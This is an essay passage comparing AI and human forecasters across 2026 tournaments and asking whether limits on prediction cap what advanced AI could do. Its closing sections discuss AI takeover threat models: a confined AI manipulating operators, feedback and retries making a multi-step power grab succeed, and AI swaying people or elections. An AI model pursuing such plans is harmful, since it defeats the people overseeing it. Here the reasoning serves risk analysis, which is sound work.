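The summer 2026 figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, and the interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 93% of the time. The interval still allows for a modest lead on either side, equivalent to the bots forecasting anything from 56% to 64%, so the result doesn't prove the teams were equal. But the interval rules out a lead like the one the professionals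 had in 2025, and Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals were winning "by a large margin" is now out of date.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. But a team of bots can match a team of people, probably because averaging helps the bots more. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Averaging all 274 bots in summer gave a score of only −12.1, because the weak forecasters added errors that didn't cancel out.

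In spring, the bots beat the professionals on numerical questions but lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small. The professionals did better on 64% of all questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin.

The professionals may be using AI themselves. Skilled forecasters increasingly use language models for research, and in one experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. The contest is best seen as AI alone against people who are free to use AI. It provides little evidence of how professionals would do without AI, or how much a professional could add to the best bots' forecasts.

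### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest, in which hundreds of people and bots compete individually on about 50 questions each season. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), a repost of a press article, reports that a bot from the start-up Mantic came eighth out of 549 in summer 2025, the first bot to make the top ten. In spring 2026, a bot from another start-up, Preseen, came third.

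That July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). On 3 October, the Colombian newspaper La República reported that an AI had won one of the world's most important forecasting tournaments for the first time, ahead of 884 other participants (Ibañez Pita, 2026, *La IA ahora juega sus cartas en los pronósticos*). This was probably the summer Cup, given the timing and the August standings. The autumn Cup doesn't end until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

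Winning the Cup takes luck as well as skill. If the ten leaders in August were equally good and five were bots, a bot would win half the time. A bot's victory is therefore consistent with the best bots and the best people being about level, and doesn't show that bots are ahead. Rankings also change a lot between seasons. Of the spring top ten, only two people were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup, along with two bots. Another of Preseen's bots had dropped to about 40th.

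De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 de Neufville thought the models were close, but compared the tournament results to exhibition matches. The contest between professionals and bots is the stricter test, and its results support the same conclusion.

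### Cost and speed

The clearest advantage of AI forecasters is that they are cheap. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander's July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and $8 to produce an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. Its rationale was that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that few people would keep using a preventive spray against a mild illness, and that nobody measures colds well enough to confirm a fall. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three forecasts could share the same mistake, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

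A forecast from top human forecasters can take days and cost tens of thousands of dollars per question, according to an article reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours. Anthony Vassalo, who helps run forecasting at the research organisation RAND, said that people would need months just to make first forecasts on all the questions RAND would like to follow. By contrast, the more successful prize-winning bots on Metaculus in autumn 2025 cost about $1.40 per question.

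Speed can also improve accuracy, because a machine can do a full analysis where people often rely on a hunch to save time. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

The founder of one start-up told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The AI may have done this by finding small pricing errors in hundreds of markets before anyone else did, which wouldn't require it to forecast better than the best people. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

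### Questions that nobody has tested

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. Metaculus has to settle its contest questions within a season, and half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider them almost decided. A system could do well on these questions and still be poor at forecasting events ten years away.

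Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to make a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, suspected that the question was too unusual for them, but admitted that this was a convenient thing to believe. Nobody has shown that human superforecasters are good at such questions either. Specialists in AI have sometimes predicted its progress better than superforecasters have.

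By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised systems. The first open problem Alexander lists is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash.

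People often need conditional forecasts to make decisions, but these forecasts are hard to check. If the Democrats win, we learn whether the market crashes under them, but never what would have happened had they lost. A forecaster might say that a Democratic victory would raise the risk of a crash from 10% to 15%, but no single election can show whether that is right. Researchers could test claims like this by comparing many similar decisions, or by assigning some of them at random as in a medical trial, but they can't do either with a national election.

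## Are the best human forecasters already near the ceiling?

AI now matches the best human forecasters on short-term questions about world events. Both may be near the ceiling, the best accuracy possible with the information available, or AI may keep improving and surpass humans. The evidence doesn't yet settle which, but it suggests some room for improvement on ordinary political questions, and probably more on questions about cause and effect and about the progress of AI itself.

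### The prediction that AI won't pull ahead

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that people's main weakness is speed, which is why machines beat them so easily at chess, but that speed matters in few real tasks. They think most forecasting error is irreducible and that trained people have already removed most of the rest.

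Their prediction applies especially to teams of people who use simple automated tools. They admit they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration, so a machine that beat people only by correcting such faults might not refute their view. The 2026 results are consistent with the prediction, because a tie is not a meaningful lead. Neither of them seems to have commented publicly on those results.

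In *AI and Its Consequences*, critics gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI by the end of November 2026. That date has passed, and whether AI has done so depends on the standard. The critics would have accepted either a win over superforecasters working without AI, which no large test has clearly shown, or a better Brier score than a respected forecasting site such as Metaculus. In an interview with The Transcript Desk, *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch says that several AI systems are already ahead of the Metaculus community's combined forecast.

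Writing on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, Alexander had found no decisive refutation of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but proposed watching whether AI keeps improving after it matches the best human forecasters. He expected the trend to give a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one within two. If AI levels off near the best humans, people may be close to the limit in other skills too, but if it keeps improving, it may far surpass them in those skills as well. The first AI victory in the Metaculus Cup, which Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September, is consistent with either outcome.

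Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. But he argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that this would reveal little about AI's other skills. Nobody can be better than anyone else at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure chance, but that doesn't limit what AI can do in mathematics.

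### Why the ceiling is hard to measure

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ideal answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but we see only one outcome. Suppose 300 of 1,000 events happen. Perhaps each had a 30% chance and no available information could have improved on that estimate, so the best possible Brier score was 0.21. Or perhaps a good enough forecaster could have used available clues to identify exactly those 300, so the best possible score was zero. Because the outcomes are the same in both cases, repeated failures to beat the best forecasters can't prove that they have reached the ceiling, though a better forecaster would prove that they hadn't.

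In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander calculates that Metaculus's professional forecasters have a Brier score 0.13 better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. They therefore score about 0.12, and because a perfect score is 0, they could improve by at most that much. The irreducible part of their error could be anything from almost none of the 0.12 to almost all of it.

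Mistakes in the answers can also make the ceiling look lower than it is. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions and later determine the answers. When an expert checked 100 of the answers, two had "yes" and "no" reversed, so even perfect foresight would have scored about 0.02 rather than 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134, so better models were still reducing avoidable error.

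### Clues from lead time, pooling and agreement

Forecasts usually improve as an event approaches, because more news arrives. Dominus compared two market prices for each of 3,175 ForecastBench questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the price ten days later scored 0.0767, so ten days of news lowered the score by about 0.008. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the newer price by roughly 0.02, more than twice as much. These margins are very uncertain, but if they hold up, some of the error in market prices was avoidable even without later news.

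Some of the information that forecasters lack is about the present. Schwarz estimates that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is research and reasoning about things people can already check. In 2024, for example, FutureSearch used dozens of leaks, rumours and other scraps of data to work out where OpenAI's revenue came from. Schwarz says press reports at the time were badly wrong about this. An AI that can read without tiring has room to improve on human forecasts wherever people have overlooked such evidence.

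If averaging several people's forecasts improves the score, some of their individual errors were avoidable. In Metaculus's spring contest, the best result came from a team of four bots, and adding bots beyond about ten made the forecasts worse. When averaging stops helping, the remaining error may be unavoidable, or everyone may be making the same mistake. For example, if every forecaster has read the same wrong report of how many seats a coalition holds, averaging their forecasts won't correct the error.

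Agreement between AI systems is weak evidence for the same reason. Most of them use the same few language models and the same news, and many also use the same market prices. Of 531 sets of forecasts that Dominus examined, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with those prices. Agreement would be stronger evidence if very different systems stalled at the same accuracy for a year or two while AI kept improving at other things. The bots have only just caught up with the professionals, so it is too early to see a plateau.

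### Football, films and chess

Reeves bases the case for a low ceiling partly on a 2010 study of American football, baseball and film revenues. The typical error of prediction markets was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for sport and 6% smaller for films. Reeves compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather, where even a superintelligence could add little.

Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make results unpredictable by using salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this and found that in football games between a generally winning team and a generally losing one, the best market's error was still only about 4% smaller than the simple model's. But Alexander also points out that sports markets' Brier scores are only 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50%, less than a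 third of the professionals' improvement on Metaculus. World events therefore seem more predictable than sport, although that doesn't tell us how much further forecasts of them could improve.

Alexander then guesses at the ceiling by assuming that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. To see what this means in practice, take events to which a market gives a 50% chance, and suppose a better forecaster gives them different probabilities, with an average of 50% and a variance of v. If both are well calibrated,

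$$\text{better forecaster's expected Brier score} = 0.25 - v$$

$$\text{average forecast for events that happen} = 0.5 + 2v$$

Alexander estimates the second quantity, and the first follows from it.

| Size of the improvement | Average forecast for events that happen | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| As large as markets' lead over simple models | 54% | 0.23 |
| As large as the lead of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over ordinary superforecasters | 56% | 0.22 |
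| As large as the gap between top human chess and perfect play | 62% | 0.19 |

A forecaster would score 0.23 by sorting these toss-ups into two equal groups, one with a 36% chance of happening and the other with 64%. For a score of 0.19, the chances would be about 26% and 74%. That difference would matter to anyone planning around a possible war. Alexander calls the calculations "napkin math" and says they relied partly on AI. They are also valid only if forecasting resembles one of these other cases, which Reeves disputes. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%.

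### Replaying a simulated world

A computer game, unlike real history, can be replayed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute built on Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. Forecasters read a report on the state of the game at turn 60, then answer questions about later turns. One question is whether the Komi, who have 19 cities, will have more than 25 by turn 240. The game then continues until the answers are known.

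Researchers could also restart the same saved game many times with different random numbers. Suppose the Komi pass 25 cities in 640 of 1,000 replays. The true chance is then about 64%, give or take three percentage points, and the irreducible error is 0.64 × 0.36, or 0.23. This one question would show that a forecast of 74% was about ten points too high. Detecting such an error with real events would take hundreds of questions.

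Lee and colleagues list these replays as future work, so they haven't yet measured the ceiling. The replays would set a slightly unfair standard, because each starts from the complete saved game, while forecasters see only a report. To find the best forecast possible from the report, researchers would have to replay many different games consistent with the report.

The results so far come from single continuations of 11 games. Across nine AI models, most of them from 2025, the average Brier score was 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the models did worse than that on average at the two longer ranges. They answered questions about the report itself almost perfectly, so their poor long-range scores weren't simply due to misreading it.

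These models could clearly have forecast better, but the test doesn't yet show whether skilled people could. Ten volunteers from the general public answered 24 questions, and their average forecast was no better than giving every possible answer the same probability. Freeciv also has fixed rules and computer opponents that don't adapt as people would, so its ceiling could be quite different from that of real politics. Testing superforecasters on replayed games would still show whether skilled people tend to get close to the ceiling when it is known.

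### Conditional and causal questions

Forecasters may have more room for improvement on questions about what would happen if somebody acted differently. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some event happens, but voters and governments usually want to know what that event would cause.

Suppose a country has a 50% chance of a slump before its next election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if there is a slump and 40% of the time otherwise. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy a year later is 70% after a slump and 20% without one. A correct conditional forecast would then be a 53% chance of a bad economy if the opposition wins and about 33% if it loses. Voters might conclude that the opposition harms the economy, even though the election result has no effect on it.

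A forecaster can avoid this mistake by making separate forecasts for the cases with and without a slump. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people to forecast but would take an AI fairly little computing power. Alexander reports that at least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a circumstance that matters.

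AI has not been good at conditional questions so far. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. A year later, experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters.

Researchers can use Freeciv to test causal forecasts directly. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as switching a civilisation's government to a republic, and let the game continue. Telling the models about the change made their forecasts for the altered game only modestly more accurate. In one pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 when it had to take the new government into account. The second score is much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, though newer models may do better.

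### Forecasts of AI progress

Skilled forecasters' clearest recent failure was in predicting AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

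Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry million-dollar rewards, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the one on the equations of fluid motion. Earlier that summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, so AI forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

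Some of this error was avoidable. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that people who extended existing trends predicted AI's abilities well, though they did worse on politics and culture. Todd admits misreading test scores, which tend to follow a curve where a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. But Todd also says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so not all of the error was due to poor judgement.

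The many missed forecasts are also not fully independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong about revenue, mathematics and programming together. Subject knowledge also doesn't always help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament on risks such as AI, climate change and pandemics. On these questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

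### Markets and trading profits

Markets set an unusual ceiling because their prices come to reflect what successful traders know. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a government falls costs 60 cents, and an AI correctly puts the chance at 70%. Buying the contract earns ten cents on average. But the AI's purchases push up the price, and once it reaches 70 cents, buying more earns nothing on average. Anyone can then read the AI's forecast from the price.

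An AI might therefore match the market only because other AI systems are already trading in it. The Financial Times's finding that an AI did no better than the market on American interest rates doesn't show that either had reached the limit. Markets can also overreact. Good Judgment says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders swung towards expecting no further rate rises, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. But this is one example, chosen by a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts.

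AI systems can profit from trading without forecasting better than people, so reported profits are not strong evidence that AI has passed the human ceiling. Schwarz says that most AI systems making money on the prediction market Polymarket do this. Some offer to buy at 58 cents and sell at 60, and keep the difference. Others buy a "yes" for 45 cents on one site and a "no" for 50 on another, which together cost 95 cents and pay $1 whatever happens. Others trade on news before people have read it. All three strategies reward speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept as a human weakness.

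Preseen, the start-up that reportedly turned $35 into $2 million, would have had to double its money about every two weeks. Without a record of the individual bets, outsiders can't tell how much of the reported gain came from better forecasts and how much from quickly finding small pricing errors.

FutureSearch reports beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by the market's overall movements. It published its stock rankings in August 2025, before the results were known, which rules out data leakage. But luck could still explain the gain. If such a portfolio's returns typically vary by 15% a year, about three in a hundred portfolios chosen without skill would be at least 25% ahead after ten months. Companies also have less reason to report portfolios that did badly. Schwarz says FutureSearch's results on prediction markets fluctuate wildly because it has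 made too few trades.

Better evidence comes from recording an AI's forecasts and the market price at the same moment and scoring both, which removes any advantage from fast trading. Most systems on ForecastBench don't beat the market price on this test, but Cassi's beat it by an estimated 0.022 in Brier score (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.040). Like Bridgewater's results, this suggests that market prices still leave out some useful information. But the superforecasters beat the market by nearly as much, so the result doesn't show that AI has surpassed the best people.

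## Do limits on prediction limit what advanced AI could achieve?

AI may never forecast elections or wars much better than the best human forecasters. Some researchers conclude from limits like this that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be less powerful than many people imagine. Critics reply that power depends less on predicting far ahead than on noticing what happens and reacting to it. The limits rule out some kinds of plan, but a capable AI wouldn't need most of them.

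### A ceiling on some skills

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos makes such an intellect impossible. Even an AI with unlimited reasoning ability and computing power would have to rely on imperfect measurements of the world. Extra intelligence soon stops helping much with tasks that depend on predicting a chaotic system.

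An AI might barely outperform people at a task because people already do it almost perfectly, or because it is too hard for either people or AI to do well. AI Impacts gives tic-tac-toe as an example of the first and planning many bounces ahead in pinball as an example of the second. Chess fits neither case, since computers have beaten the best human players since 1997.

Heninger and Johnson particularly object to a kind of story they have heard in discussions of AI risk. In it, a confined AI says something to its operator, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with the AI controlling deadly factories. They call this ridiculous because at some point the outcome will depend on something chaotic. Even without chaos, ordinary uncertainty would probably ruin the plan. If it has 20 steps and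 each goes as predicted 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 12% of the time.

They also think people may be harder to manipulate than some fear. An AI with an exact copy of someone's brain could try thousands of sentences on the copy and use whichever worked best, but chaos in the brain probably rules out such a copy.

Believing in limits on prediction is consistent with expecting AI to change the world. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that even incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under gravity, only marginally further ahead than today's people and computers can. The other limits he lists on what intelligence can do are missing data, slow experiments, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He still argues that AI could defeat most diseases within five to ten years of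 becoming smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

### Long horizons and Swedish executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue more broadly that extra ability helps less as the prediction horizon gets longer. Their argument doesn't require chaos in the strict sense. A sophisticated model may predict next week much better than a simple one, but at long range neither beats a rule of thumb that anyone reasonably able can use.

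They therefore expect AI to be most useful for work that people can check soon after it is finished, such as a bridge design or software. They expect it to have little advantage in setting the strategy of a company or a country. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against one run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would do much better. If they are right, people with AI tools could compete with an AI that was trying to take over.

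Their evidence includes figures from *Who Becomes A Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), based on tests that Swedish men took at about 18 for military service. Scores range from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Profession | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
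| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman take this to mean that fast, accurate thinking matters less in jobs with long time horizons. If leadership depended mainly on such thinking, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

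Heninger and Johnson aren't convinced. Finding good rules of thumb for a complicated system is itself difficult, so long-range work may take as much skill as short-range work, even though each extra bit of intelligence helps less. The Swedish figures would also look like this if companies had to trade intelligence against something else, such as charisma. The military's assessment of non-cognitive ability gives this some support, since the heads of large companies scored about 1.5 standard deviations above average on it, compared with roughly 1 or slightly less on the cognitive test. But neither score fully explains who gets the top job. According to Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company*, a large company often has more than a hundred employees who score higher than its chief executive on the qualities people associate with managers.

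The table also contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman. They count decisions that affect more people as having a longer horizon, yet chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company. This may be because large companies get the first choice of candidates, but if so, they seem to value ability when they choose. The gap between doctors and the heads of large companies is also only about a third of a standard deviation. An AI might differ from both groups far more than they differ from each other, so we can learn little about it by comparing two groups of clever people.

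Many long-range questions differ from weather forecasting. Next month's temperature will probably be close to the average, so a simple baseline does about as well as the best model. Wealth and technology don't return to an average in this way. A company that makes slightly better decisions can invest the profits and be much further ahead after ten years, even if nobody could have predicted its exact path.

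Heninger and Johnson conclude that the skill gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than people expect, but not close to zero. They think humans with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence.

### An argument that also rules out human planning

Critics of the argument from chaos say it would also imply that people can't plan very well, since planning requires prediction, chaos is common, and nobody can predict chaotic systems. Yet people have built cities and travelled to the Moon in the same chaotic world. Anyone arguing that AI would do little better would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. AI's success at forecasting weather and predicting protein shapes suggests that they hadn't, at least in those fields.

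A capable planner can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable steps. Professional pinball players do this by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger's essay, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one critic quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue. Others note that a player who cared only about winning could cheat, for example by steering the ball with a magnet.

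The same discussion mentions a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors. Predicting a person's choice takes some psychology, and nobody does it reliably. The robot instead uses a high-speed camera to see which shape the person's hand is starting to make, and forms the winning shape almost at once.

Heninger and Johnson concede that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system, make it irrelevant, or choose which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. They also suggest that any intelligent designer will tend to make the world less chaotic, because planning is easier in a predictable one. That leaves a smaller set of chaotic systems that nobody can control or work around.

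### How feedback replaces foresight

Suppose a vehicle is driving along a narrow ridge, and its distance from the centre line doubles every second. It falls off once it is a metre from the centre. It starts 1 cm off, but the driver doesn't know this and follows a route fixed in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. The vehicle is 2 cm off after one second, 64 cm after six, and over the edge after seven. Starting a thousand times closer to the line would delay the fall only until the seventeenth second.

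Now give the vehicle a cheap sensor that is accurate to within 1 cm. Every second it measures its distance from the centre, $x_n$, with some error $e_n$, and steers back by twice the measured amount:

$$x_{n+1} = 2x_n - 2(x_n + e_n) = -2e_n$$

The old error cancels out, leaving only twice the latest measurement error. The vehicle therefore stays within 2 cm of the centre for as long as it drives, and never has to steer by more than 6 cm in a second. This doesn't require predicting where it would be a minute later without steering.

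Feedback fails if it is too slow or too weak. If each measurement is k seconds old by the time the vehicle acts on it, the measurement error has doubled k more times, and the vehicle can be up to $2^{k+1}$ cm from the centre. With a delay of five seconds it stays within 64 cm, but with six it can fall. If the vehicle can steer by at most 10 cm a second, it can't recover once it is more than 10 cm from the centre, because the doubling then adds more than the steering removes.

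So the vehicle only has to predict as far ahead as its own delay. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes a way to do this for systems that move as fast as the equipment controlling them, by calculating each correction one or more cycles early. A commenter on Heninger's essay writes that speed, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. If an AI reacts a hundred times faster than a person, it can manage with much cruder forecasts.

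*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to control a chaotic system with small adjustments. Such a system typically has infinitely many repeating paths, all unstable, so it passes close to one, drifts away and later passes close to another. An engineer can choose a useful path, wait until the system comes near it, and then keep the system there by slightly adjusting one setting on each pass. The engineer can work out both the paths and the right adjustments from measurements of the system's past behaviour, without knowing its equations.

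The smaller the adjustments the engineer can make, the longer the wait for the system to come close enough to the desired path. In simulations, Ott and colleagues found that random noise occasionally knocked the system off the path, and it then wandered chaotically until it came near the path again. When there was little noise, the system still spent most of its time on the path. Later in 1990, another team used this method to control a real laboratory system and switch it between two paths at will.

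Chaos can even help with control. Ott and Spano explain in *Controlling Chaos* (1995) that the sensitivity that prevents long-range prediction also lets tiny pushes steer a chaotic system, whereas in a stable system they would have only small effects. Amodei's example of a chaotic system is three bodies moving under gravity. In the 1980s, NASA exploited the sensitivity of such a system to send the spacecraft ISEE-3 past the Moon several times and on to a comet, using little fuel. The controllers didn't need a perfect forecast at the start because they could correct the spacecraft's course along the way.

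Some decisions can't be corrected. In the American Economic Association's example, farmers can't switch crops mid-season if the weather turns out badly. Many other decisions can change as new information arrives. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) models a planner who can keep adjusting but has to pay for each change. It finds that short-range forecasts can be much more important than long-range ones, even when adjustments are expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

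Feedback could also make the 20-step plan likely to succeed, even if the AI gets no better at predicting. Suppose the AI notices when a step fails and can try it once more, again with a 90% chance of success. Each step then works 99% of the time, and the whole plan works 82% of the time. With two extra tries per step, the plan works 98% of the time.

### Small edges and many attempts

A slight advantage in prediction can also be worth a lot if an AI can use it often enough. Suppose an AI makes independent, even-money bets of $100 each and wins 52% of them.

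| Number of bets | Chance of being ahead | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | $4 |
| 100 | 62% | $400 |
| 1,000 | 89% | $4,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.997% | $40,000 |

This AI is barely better than a coin toss by the usual measure of accuracy. Its expected Brier score is 0.2496, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. So even if the best human forecasters are close to the limit of what can be predicted, a small further improvement could be valuable to anyone who can apply it to thousands of decisions.

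Reinvesting the winnings makes the advantage larger. If the AI stakes 4% of its money on each bet, which maximises long-run growth here, its money typically doubles about every 870 bets. After 10,000 bets it would typically have around 3,000 times its starting amount, though luck could make the result far higher or lower.

Real opportunities are rarely this good. A fee of $4 per bet would wipe out the profit, and large bets move prices. The bets may also fail together, since an AI with one mistaken belief about the economy could lose thousands of them at once. If every pair of bets has a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 bets spread risk only as well as about 99 independent ones, and the chance of being ahead falls to around 65%.

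Making many attempts also helps when each one is unlikely to succeed. If each new battery idea has a 5% chance of working, 100 independent ideas give a 99.4% chance that at least one will work. This approach requires that failures do little damage and that successes can be recognised reliably. Testing drug candidates in a test tube meets both conditions fairly well, while trying out national economic policies meets neither.

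Amodei expects a powerful AI to run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies couldn't make cells grow faster, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. But many discoveries don't depend on each other, so the copies could pursue them at the same time. Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, yet took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. More or better researchers might have seen this much earlier, without forecasting anything. He thinks AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

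### Claims about AI power

The limits on prediction are a strong objection to stories in which an AI sets off a long, exact chain of consequences by arranging one small event. They also count against the idea that an AI could control someone's behaviour for years with a single sentence, or predict which day a hurricane will hit a city next summer.

Limits on prediction are a much weaker objection to the idea that AI could manipulate people by ordinary means. Con artists watch how their victims respond and change their story, without needing to simulate anyone's brain. An AI in a long conversation gets the same feedback with every reply. AI Impacts accepts that people might be controllable even if they aren't predictable. Heninger and Johnson suggest studying the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed, to see how limited manipulation is, but they hadn't done this when they wrote.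 An AI that talks to millions of people could also have a large effect on an election by changing very few minds in any one town.

The limits also don't show that people would be safe in a conflict with AI. Chaos makes the world unpredictable for everyone, and as a commenter on Heninger's essay observes, an AI could win by outperforming humans, without overcoming the limits of physics. It could do that by working faster, making fewer mistakes and never getting tired, even if it could predict no further ahead than its opponents.

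An AI's opponents would also have feedback. A security team can notice an intruder and disconnect the server without being as clever as the intruder or having foreseen the attack. And a plan to seize power may allow few retries, because a failed attempt would put people on their guard, so the AI would have to rely more on predicting correctly in advance.

Another commenter makes the point with the board game Go, in which even a perfect player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. In the real world, the extra stones are resources like money, laboratories, computers and access to other people's systems, which intelligence can't always replace. Scientists can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, but testing, manufacturing and approving it may take a year or more. The commenter who had said that AI only has to beat humans replied that this is little comfort, since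 people are trying to give AI as many of these resources as they can. If so, the power of advanced AI will depend less on how far ahead it can predict than on what people allow it to observe and control, and on how quickly they can step in when something goes wrong.
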